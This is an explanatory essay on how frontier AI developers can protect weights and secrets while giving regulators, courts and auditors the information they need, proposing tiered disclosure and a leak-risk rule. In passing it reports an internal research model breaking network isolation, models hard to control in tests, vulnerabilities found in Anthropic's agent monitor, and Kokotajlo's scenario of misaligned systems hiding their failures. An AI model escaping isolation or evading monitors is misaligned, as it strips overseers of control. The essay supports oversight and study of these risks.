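# Keeping frontier AI development secure while letting government oversee it

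## What frontier AI developers keep secret, and who oversees them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the information they hold would let a thief run a powerful model without safeguards. Governments, courts and outside auditors need some of the same information to judge whether the model is safe. For example, a regulator may need a test report to learn how well a model finds software flaws, but a hacker could learn from the same report why the model is worth stealing.

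### What a developer holds

The obvious target for theft is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on them because they embody the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training. Reproducing the weights would require all of these, but someone who has copied them needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the hardware to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Theft of weights is a concern only for closed models, which outsiders can use only through an interface that the developer controls. RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) defines open models as those whose weights anyone can download.

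Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods, for training or running models, that would help a rival build its own. They are very valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also a RAND report, notes that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Algorithmic secrets are also harder to guard than weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a defender can watch for a transfer of that size, but a method can leak through a conversation or a screen that a visitor happens to see.

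Training code contains many of these methods. Training data is only partly secret, because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators.

The rest is mostly information about the models and the company: how it protects its systems and watches its staff, what its tests found, and what has gone wrong. The secrets also include models the company has not released. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, lists several kinds. Some exist only to do internal work, such as monitoring other models. "Helpful-only" versions lack the usual safeguards, and staff use them to measure what a model can do when it refuses nothing. Researchers also deliberately train "model organisms" to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour.

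### Four reasons for withholding information

Of the reasons for secrecy, protection from theft is the easiest to defend. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported that OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft. Other outsiders got access through an interface that kept the weights and source code under OpenAI's control, the company said. This benefits both OpenAI and anyone a criminal could hurt with a stolen model. Computer-crime law punishes thieves, and some rules also require developers to protect their models. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, must protect their models against insiders and against models that try to copy themselves to outside systems.

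A trade secret is information that is commercially valuable because others don't know it, and that its owner takes steps to protect. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how a developer divides its computing power between internal and public models. Rivals could infer the developer's research strategy from these figures. It is hard to see how a terrorist would gain from them, so the benefit of secrecy goes to the company and its investors. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue anyone who misappropriates it.

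The government decides who may see classified information, and companies have little say. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes evaluations in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models) and US national laboratories use classified datasets to find out whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer would have no right to publish those datasets, even to prove how thorough the tests were. Executive orders restrict classified information to cleared people, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear-weapons data, and these restrictions are meant to benefit the country as a whole.

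Developers may also keep secrets because they fear embarrassment or liability. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer that lets its models work for long stretches with little human review could face public or regulatory scrutiny if it disclosed this. They think high-level summaries and confidential reports can address most worries about trade secrets, but concede that no such arrangement removes the risk that a regulator will dislike what it finds. This secrecy benefits managers and shareholders and may harm everyone else. No law protects a company from embarrassment as such, and some laws require disclosure. California's SB 53, for example, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and only 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt.

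Outsiders often cannot tell why a developer is withholding information. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published anything about safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which developers usually report such tests. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, for weeks nobody outside Google could say whether it had tested the model at all. The missing reports would have looked the same from outside whether the cause was late paperwork, commercial caution or alarming results.

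### Who might steal it, and how well developers guard it

The possible thieves are criminals, rival firms, insiders and states. In 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Rival firms would profit most from algorithmic secrets. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on much else, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Insiders can also cause leaks by accident, as when a staff member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, on the day Anthropic opened it to a few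 selected partners. States are the most dangerous thieves, and their thefts are the hardest to count because most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them.

RAND's report defines five security levels by the attackers each can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, SL2 stops most professional hackers looking for an easy target, and SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading state-sponsored groups, which can mount more than a hundred a year. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Among many other measures, it would require eight independent layers of security and, except for models in production use, storage on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that reaching it would probably take help from the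 national security community. Its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Estimates of developers' current security levels are partly guesswork. Google has described Gemini 2.5 as "aligned with RAND SL2". *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers in 2026 at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures in place at Anthropic. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, gave a similar estimate but cautioned that no public source gives the real levels. If SL3 is about right, a determined intelligence service could probably steal the weights of the strongest models. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now provides a first set of SL5 requirements, but it isn't evidence that any developer meets them.

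### The overseers and their decisions

Several bodies oversee frontier AI developers. Each has a different decision to make, and that decision determines what it needs to know.

| Overseer | What it must decide | What it therefore needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Executive agencies | Whether to delay or limit a model's release, and what defences to prepare | Dangerous capabilities, ahead of release; who will get access; how secure the model is |
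| Regulators | Whether a developer obeys the law and its own safety framework | Risk assessments, incident reports, evidence that safeguards work |
| Legislators | Whether to change the law | Where capabilities are heading and where present rules fail; seldom technical detail |
| Courts | Who is in the right in a particular dispute | Whatever evidence bears on that dispute, sensitive or not |
| Independent auditors | Whether a developer's safety claims are true | Test data, internal documents, and access to models and staff |
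| The public | What to use, whom to trust, how to vote | How models should behave, what the risks are, who can use the strongest capabilities |

In the United States, the executive branch has lately been the most active of these, with little law behind it. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no stated threshold for doing so. On 12 June the Commerce Department used an export-control order against two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all users. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the White House's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer",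 according to a memo cited in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026).

In that last case, OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch and passed on details of the partners, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Neither account mentions weights or training methods, and it isn't obvious why a decision about customers would have required them. A body that had to check security itself would need more information. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies how US industries such as nuclear power and chemicals enforce security standards. It sketches a similar regime for AI, with inspections and government penetration tests, in which each developer would also submit a security plan for approval, though that plan would be very useful to anyone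 trying to break in.

Most regulators with binding powers over frontier models are outside the US federal government. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which are substantially identical, require developers to publish a safety framework, with redactions where necessary. The EU's AI Office receives more detailed reports from companies that have signed the Code of Practice. Foreign governments can also lose access to models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, until US authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

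Legislators rely largely on testimony. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) testified for the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, at a House subcommittee hearing on AI security on 4 June 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reported that in November Representative Greg Casar called for the public to hear directly from worried employees of those companies. Courts are slower and hear only the disputes that somebody brings, such as Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026.

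Auditors examine developers' systems most closely. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. He could hardly have done that from published documents. Publishing the vulnerabilities before Anthropic had fixed them would have helped an attacker, or a misbehaving model, evade the monitors.

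### Models in use before outsiders know of them

Much of this oversight begins at product launch, when the developer may already have been using the model for some time. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) collects the known cases. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in 2023. An early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Some information about the model came out in March, but only because Anthropic had misconfigured its website's publishing system.

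Part of the delay before release is good, since safety testing takes time. But during those weeks, staff may work with versions that have no safeguards, and the models often have access to company code and training systems, where a malicious employee or a misbehaving model could tamper with the next generation of models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that internal use is "upstream" of release, because a company that uses its best model to speed up its own research is already settling what the public will get later, and when. Outsiders who examine only released models see them after those choices have been made.

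The gap may also widen, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner if competitors can't use it. On 24 November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, and that some had proved hard to control in tests. Both companies were reportedly discussing whether to keep the most capable ones in-house. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Axios's sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how bad the problem is, but OpenAI has confirmed one serious episode. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal research model broke through its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

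Laws have begun to cover developers' internal use of their models, but only loosely. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to report on it every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU AI Act does not state explicitly whether internal use counts. Kwon and Casper see another gap in the unclear boundary between "research", which is exempt, and "deployment", which is regulated, because a developer can have a model doing daily work and still call it research. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code of Practice specifies which facts about internal models a developer must disclose, so a company could presumably file its summary on time and still tell the regulator very little.

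## Whether security and oversight really conflict

A developer that tells its regulator very little can defend itself with a simple argument:

1. Overseers need information about a model to judge whether it is safe.
2. Anyone who receives that information may leak it, on purpose or by accident.
3. Leaked information helps thieves, rival firms and hostile states.
4. So more oversight means less security.

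Each of the three premises is partly true, but the conclusion is too broad because the risk of disclosing information depends heavily on who receives it and how detailed it is.

### Testing the premises

Overseers often can't say in advance what information they will need. In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, an evaluator at METR described questioning OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR had to justify beforehand why each fact it hoped to publish mattered to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but it couldn't ask a developer to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a tiny group inside METR could discuss the answers. When more people saw them, they raised considerations that the group had missed. Sharing information with fewer people protects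 it better, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice a mistake.

The risk of a leak depends on who receives the information and how many people already know it. Government staff and contractors are both weak points, as the xAI and Mythos Preview leaks showed. Telling five auditors a fact that hundreds of employees know adds little risk, but telling them one that only six people know nearly doubles the number who could leak it.

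How much a leak helps an adversary depends on what leaks. A thief who has the weights can run the model, but someone who has only read the results of its hacking tests still has to steal the weights.

Developers can therefore use tiered disclosure, giving different audiences different amounts of detail about the same matter. Anthropic, for example, needed every detail of the vulnerabilities that METR's David Rein found, while the public could learn that he had found several without learning how to exploit them. Similarly, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* generally recommends publishing information about how far developers have automated their own research, but accepts that some particularly sensitive items may be suitable only for the US government.

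Security and oversight conflict most over algorithmic secrets. Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a new training method is too dangerous to use. Somebody must explain the method to the regulator, and anyone who understands it can carry it away in their head. A summary that left out how the method works would be safe to share, but the regulator couldn't use it to make the decision. Model weights are an easier case, because an auditor can test a model on the developer's own machines without taking a copy. The conflict is also much milder for test results and incident reports.

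### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

The conflict argument also leaves out the harm that secrecy can do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, argued in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) that this harm could be catastrophic. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

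He guessed that developers typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. (GPT-4's gap of six months fits this range, but Mythos Preview's gap of six weeks was shorter.) He expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a shutdown by the government. Secrecy would also be easier, since the system could do much of the research itself and fewer employees would need to know.

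A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was aligned, meaning that it had the goals and limits its makers intended. Kokotajlo distinguished alignment failures that people can notice and fix from failures that lead the system to stop people noticing or fixing them. A single failure of the second kind could be disastrous if the system were more capable than its makers and had broad access to their computers. He thought a hurried project should expect at least a few such failures. Because so few people would be checking, and most of them would be under pressure to finish, he thought the most likely result was a misaligned system that its makers believed was aligned.

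Kokotajlo also worried that, even if alignment succeeded, the people who controlled the AI could use it to take over the US government or to avoid being held to account for earlier recklessness. He expected the company to bring in the White House, but he thought this would help little. A president who had already joined the project would tend to see a whistleblower as a traitor, and would hesitate to consult many outside experts because each of them might leak. Officials would then be using the argument that security conflicts with oversight to keep out the people most likely to catch an error.

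Kokotajlo proposes that developers keep model weights unpublished, so that terrorists can't get them, but let the public know what the latest systems can do and let scientists study them. Once a developer's models passed some threshold, it would publish its best internal test scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it used internally. It would also publish a safety case, a structured argument that its systems are safe, and let employees criticise it in public without prior approval. He claims that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety case, but gives no calculation.

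He had once opposed openness because he thought it would make companies and countries race harder. By 2025 he believed they were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out what American developers were doing anyway. He said he wasn't confident in this, but much of his case for openness depends on it, because publishing does little harm if the main adversary already knows what a developer would publish.

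### What the Manhattan Project hid, and from whom

Kokotajlo's historical example is the Manhattan Project. He writes that its leaders kept it secret from Congress but failed to keep it secret from the Soviet Union. In fact, some congressional leaders knew about it. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, a study for a US defence agency, calls it a "myth" that Congress played no role. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the scientist Vannevar Bush briefed seven congressional leaders from both parties. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, later recalled that the House leaders heard about the costs, the science and the weapon's potential. They agreed to hide the money in other parts of the army's budget and to tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question it.

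Other members of Congress learned much less. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945), who was Stimson's deputy, described growing impatience in Congress with a project that employed about 120,000 people and that nobody would explain. He had told a House subcommittee in a closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion by then, but had declined to answer several other questions. Congressman Albert Engel threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, and letting two senators and two congressmen of "outstanding discretion" tour the main sites. Engel and a few colleagues eventually visited the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, according to New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

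Kokotajlo's account of the motive is better supported. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) quotes a 1942 letter in which Vannevar Bush told President Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Bush also feared that no committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction. So the project's leaders kept it secret partly to hide it from the enemy and partly to hide it from people who might have refused to fund it. The final cost was about five times Bush's estimate, and congressional leaders had asked the appropriators not to question the spending.

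Bush had some reason to expect leaks. Wellerstein notes that Senator Harry Truman, who was not one of the seven, worked out part of the project's purpose and told a constituent. Edmondson recounts that one of the briefed congressmen apparently told a reporter, who stayed silent after the Speaker of the House appealed to his patriotism. The secret did not reach an enemy in either account.

The serious leaks from the Manhattan Project came from people who worked on the bomb. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, reports that the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory. Soviet intelligence first heard of British and American interest in a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the army set up the project. Smithsonian Magazine's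 *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that it learned of the project before the FBI did. Most of the spies volunteered for ideological reasons, and keeping Congress ignorant did not stop them.

Still, the history gives less support to openness than Kokotajlo's comparison suggests. The Manhattan Project's main goal was to keep the bomb secret from Germany and Japan, and OSTI judges that it succeeded. Leaks to the Soviet Union probably brought forward the Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. In August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account meant to reveal no secrets, but Pry says that it aided the Soviet effort to separate uranium isotopes. Withholding research could also give information away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American scientists had almost stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to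 warn Stalin.

The Manhattan Project therefore supports only the claim that hiding a project from legislators does little good against an adversary with spies among the staff. It can't show what Germany would have learned if all of Congress had known. Kokotajlo assumes that China is now as well informed about American AI as Stalin was about the bomb. This is plausible if developers' security is only at about SL3, which the best state hackers could probably defeat.

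### How much openness helps rivals

Even if China already knows an AI company's secrets, other American companies may not. One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubted that these companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Published test scores, model access and employees' remarks could show competitors which research directions work and help them raise money. Competitors could also distil the models, which means training their own on the outputs. This is a serious problem for Kokotajlo, because his point about Chinese espionage doesn't answer it. The commenter suggested that the crux was how much openness would speed competitors up, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

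Another participant replied that a speed-up among rivals matters for safety only if a company with a longer lead would spend more on safety, which is also uncertain. The first commenter added that the companies that invest in security may also be the ones that invest in safety. Careless companies leak their methods anyway, so a rule requiring openness would hurt the careful ones most. However, if everyone has to share their methods, investors may fund less research into new ones, and the whole field could slow down.

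The participants came closer to agreement on misuse. Developers don't currently give academics their helpful-only models, and the commenter asked why giving them to 10,000 outsiders would be any safer. The reply was that developers could monitor all the outsiders' requests, as they already do with ordinary users. The commenter accepted that monitoring could work well, especially if people also checked a small sample of the conversations.

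A critic also objected to Kokotajlo's argument about power, saying that whoever sets the goals of a superintelligent system will hold the power, whatever the public knows. If the developer tells the president, the critic argued, power just moves from the company to the president. Kokotajlo had claimed only that a seizure of power becomes less likely when more people can see it coming. That seems right, but only if a court, a legislature or some other body can still act on what it sees.

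### From open research to a sealed data centre

The AI Futures Project has since gone much further than Kokotajlo's essay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the group published Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that the plan's first principle was to buy time and its second was "total research transparency", so that AI projects would no longer keep their research secret.

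The plan would divide data centres into two types. Inference data centres would run approved models for customers. Research data centres would train new models. The public could see almost everything the researchers there saw, including code and experiments, and anyone could buy computing time to run their own experiments on unfinished models. Weights, some training data and a few other items would go into a database that no human could view directly, not even the researchers.

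Limiting outgoing data to roughly one megabyte per second would help prevent theft of the weights. At that rate, a terabyte would take almost 12 days to leave, even if nobody else used the connection. A patient thief could wait that long, so the limit would work only together with other checks, such as a public copy of everything that leaves the site.

The AI Futures Project compared this arrangement with three others, all of which would keep the weights secure. Under filtered transparency, researchers and auditors would work inside a guarded site, and auditors would send out redacted reports. Under algorithmic security, neither group could leave or communicate with anyone outside. The third is a ban on large-scale AI research. The table shows what each arrangement assumes. The percentages are the AI Futures Project's guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak.

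| Arrangement | Trust | Theft | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Outside critics will catch mistakes that companies and officials miss | About 67% leaks, but guards can still protect weights | Companies lose interest in methods they must share at once |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors and a small group of insiders can judge safety well | About 47% leaks, mostly in the heads of staff who go home | Companies still gain from secret methods, so regulators must restrain them |
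| Algorithmic security | Auditors inside will act well with no outside supervision | About 14% leaks, if nobody can leave or send messages | Secret rival projects are a greater danger than poor regulation |
| Ban on large-scale research | Inspectors can find undeclared computing power | There are no new methods to steal | Governments will keep the ban even when breaking it would pay |

The group calls these percentages very rough and says that its members aren't security experts. If the numbers are roughly right, a guarded site whose staff go home at night still loses almost half of its new methods. Publishing the research adds 20 percentage points to that loss. Keeping everyone inside reduces it by 33 points, but does great harm to the people inside and to oversight.

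The AI Futures Project prefers total transparency because it fears poor regulation more than secret rival projects. It argues that officials who want up-to-date technical advice must now rely on employees of the companies they are trying to regulate. Openness would let academics and competitors check that advice. Many researchers also think it helps safety that people can read a model's written reasoning, but each company has a reason to explore designs that would make the reasoning unreadable, in case a rival does so first. Under total transparency, companies would gain much less from developing such designs because they would have to share them immediately. With confidential audits, they would keep the advantage and still be tempted to persuade the auditors that the designs were harmless.

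One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* objected that people could use published methods to make existing open models dangerously capable. Security at research sites couldn't prevent this, because anyone can already download those models. The same commenter thought that being first with a method would still be an advantage even if everyone had to share their methods. Another pointed out that governments can't undo total transparency if it turns out to be a mistake. The AI Futures Project itself concedes that developers might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them, since they couldn't hide the results.

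The case for a sealed site starts with the weakness of current security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that culture and economics prevent AI companies from adopting the security that superintelligence would need. Nobody can add it at the last minute, because the infrastructure takes years to build. The paper proposes a new data centre with security designed in from the start, and close coordination with counterintelligence operations that would disrupt similar projects abroad. If foreign spies already have access to the companies' hardware and software, this is a reasonable response, and publishing research would only make spying easier.

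Going further and sealing in the auditors creates a real conflict between security and oversight. The AI Futures Project considers doing this because staff can memorise methods, and because even a redacted report could contain pieces of the weights in coded form. But an auditor who can't tell anyone outside about a danger can prevent it only if they have the authority to stop the work themselves. Voters, courts and legislators would have to trust that auditor completely, with no way to find out whether the developer had deceived or corrupted the auditor.

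The choice between these arrangements depends largely on how dangerous secret rival projects would be, which is the question the AI Futures Project is least sure about. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about such projects and remain substantially uncertain. The METR evaluator at Planned Obsolescence would welcome total transparency but expects a more limited system built on outside audits. Total transparency would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. It is hard to imagine the companies or the White House accepting either loss soon.

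### Why security needs inspection

Oversight can also make a developer more secure, because organisations are often poor judges of their own security. Manhattan Project officials, for example, believed that they had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information" to foreign spies, according to a page of the project's internal history written in 1944 and quoted in Aftergood's *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014). They were wrong, even though security agents handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information during the project, most of them apparently accidental (FAS, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, 2014).

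Outsiders know even less about AI developers, since estimates of their security levels are partly guesswork. A developer may sincerely report that its security is good and be mistaken, and a written questionnaire is unlikely to reveal the mistake. A friend of the METR evaluator compared METR's questions to a security audit of a building in which the auditor can't see the blueprints and asks whether anyone knows of unlocked doors. Someone who knows of an unlocked door has probably locked it already, so the dangerous ones are those nobody has noticed.

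An inspector with access can look for security weaknesses, as Rein did at Anthropic. This made him one more person who could leak the weaknesses he found, and that risk is a reason to control carefully how inspectors work. But Anthropic could then fix the weaknesses, which it might otherwise have learned of from an attacker. In this case the added oversight probably improved security, contrary to the argument that the two conflict.

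Inspection does not guarantee security. The FBI and the Manhattan Project's own agents detected several Soviet attempts to recruit scientists and removed the people involved from secret work, but they missed Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass.

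## How to decide what stays secret and what overseers must see

An inspector who can examine everything is one more person who could leak everything, so somebody has to decide beforehand what each overseer will see. Labels such as "trade secret" and "safety information" are a poor guide, because many facts fit both. It is more useful to ask three questions about each item:

- What could an adversary do with it?
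- What decision could an overseer make with it that they couldn't make without it?
- Would a less detailed version serve the overseer as well?

If a leak would only cause embarrassment, there is no harm to weigh against the benefit of oversight. Commercial loss does count as harm. In their AI governance essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) accept that forcing companies to publish trade secrets harms innovation. They therefore want companies to publish only non-sensitive information that wouldn't weaken them against competitors, and to report more sensitive risk information to government in confidence.

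The second question protects developers from overseers who are merely curious. A legislator drafting a law on biological weapons needs to know that AI models can now help people make them, and how soon the next models will be better at it. The legislator doesn't need the test questions that established this, which might greatly help someone trying to make a weapon.

### Four levels of detail

The third question isn't a yes-or-no question, because a developer can disclose almost anything at four levels of detail: that it exists, the result, the method, and the artefact itself. For a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the developer can disclose that it ran the test, what the model scored, how staff wrote and graded the questions, or the questions themselves with the model's answers. Each level usually helps an adversary more than the one before.

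Companies often stop at the first level. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) notes that technology firms advertise their security certificates but show the audit reports only to people who sign non-disclosure agreements. Nuclear plants may likewise announce that the industry's international association has reviewed them, but the findings stay confidential. This is safe, but it tells outsiders very little, and a company may be slow to act on findings if nobody outside can hold it to them.

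Outsiders learn more from test results, but the results can mislead them if they don't know the method. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives several examples. Some developers have reported scores only for models with safeguards switched on, which look less dangerous than they would if a user got round the safeguards. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic, but readers can't compare the scores unless they know what changed.

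Most details of how developers test models for chemical and biological dangers are safe to publish. The STREAM checklist includes the number of questions, who or what graded the answers, which version of the model took the test, how well human experts did, and what score would have ruled the danger in or out. None of this would normally help anyone make a weapon. If a detail would, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave it out, give it to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and publish that party's statement in the report. Readers then have a statement from someone who has seen the questions and is not selling a model. This would not be a big change, since several developers already share many details of their tests with national institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

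### The rule, with numbers

The three questions amount to a rule. A developer should disclose an item to an audience when

*V > p × H*

where *V* is the value of the item to oversight, *p* is the probability that disclosing it to that audience leads to a leak, and *H* is the harm a leak would do. If several versions of the item pass, the best is the one with the largest value left over after subtracting *p × H*.

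The probability of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose that each of *n* people has the same chance *q* of leaking. Each keeps the secret with probability 1−*q*, so all of them keep it with probability (1−*q*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one leak is

*p* = 1 − (1−*q*)^*n*

If *q* is 1%, five recipients give a risk of about 5%, 20 give about 18%, and 100 give about 63%.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. An agency has to decide whether to delay a model that is good at hacking. The developer can send it a full test report, including working attacks, or a summary with the scores and an outline of the method. Assume the full report has a 2% chance of changing the agency's decision, and the change would avoid $500 million of harm. The full report is then worth $10 million, and a leak of it would do $100 million of harm. The summary is worth $8 million,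 and a leak of it would do $5 million of harm. Each official has a 1% chance of leaking.

| Version (illustrative) | Officials who see it | Value | Expected harm | Value left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 5 | $10m | $4.9m | $5.1m |
| Full report | 20 | $10m | $18.2m | −$8.2m |
| Summary | 5 | $8m | $0.2m | $7.8m |
| Summary | 20 | $8m | $0.9m | $7.1m |

The full report passes the rule with five officials and fails with 20. But even with five, the summary is better, because the extra detail adds $2 million of value and about $4.7 million of expected harm. The working attacks should go only to people who can't do their jobs without them, such as the engineers repairing the software the attacks exploit.

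The summary also passes whatever *q* is, because it would be worth sharing even if it were certain to leak. That is the right test for publication, where *p* is 1. But the full report is worth sending to five officials only if *q* is below about 2.1%, and nobody can estimate *q* that precisely.

By the same formula, new recipients add less risk when more people already know a secret. If six employees know it and each person has a 1% chance of leaking it, telling five auditors raises the chance of a leak by 4.6 percentage points. If 300 employees know it, telling the auditors raises the chance by only 0.2 points, because the secret already has a 95% chance of getting out.

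That last figure is unreliable because the formula assumes independence, meaning that one person's leak makes another's neither more nor less likely. But officials share offices, managers and email servers. A hacker who can read the agency's server can read the secret whether five officials have it or 50, so the agency's computer security may matter more than the number of officials who know it. If *q* includes this shared risk, the formula overstates how much risk each extra person adds. If *q* covers only personal carelessness or disloyalty, the total is too low because it omits the shared risk.

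The other inputs are no more certain. We have no good record of leaks from which to estimate *q*, which surely differs between a cleared specialist and a contractor on a short assignment. *V* also varies with how many people see the information. METR found that its staff noticed new problems when more of them saw the developers' answers, so giving more people access can be worth some extra risk. An overseer also can't put a value on a fact it has never seen, while the developer has a motive to exaggerate the harm of disclosing it. The rule is therefore most useful for finding where two parties disagree. If they accept the same rough numbers for leaks and still reach different answers, they must disagree about what the overseer could do with the information.

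### What an audit loses without each kind of information

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer could set up its own audit team reporting to the board. It uses four categories of information from Homewood and colleagues, and describes the security risk of each and how it would help an auditor.

| Category | Examples | Security risk | What it lets an auditor judge |
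|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Low | Who is responsible, and what the company intends |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, test methods | Moderate, because it shows attackers how the controls work | Whether the controls are well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Medium to high | Whether staff follow the controls in practice |
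| Technical | Weights, logs, detailed test results, infrastructure | Highest | Whether the model and its safeguards behave as the company claims |

An audit that stops at the first two categories can find a company's paperwork in order but miss problems that lead to disaster. Equifax, the US credit bureau, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but it had not fixed known software flaws, and hackers exploited them. Boeing had documented procedures for building the 737 MAX, and only audits of the work itself revealed that staff systematically failed to follow them. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the case for unrestricted access is clearest for structural information, since withholding it makes an audit superficial and releasing it does little harm. Without technical information, an auditor can't draw firm conclusions about the model. Gomez and colleagues think the auditor should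 then offer only "limited assurance" and explain what was missing. Developers can reduce the risk of technical access with secure rooms and monitored sessions.

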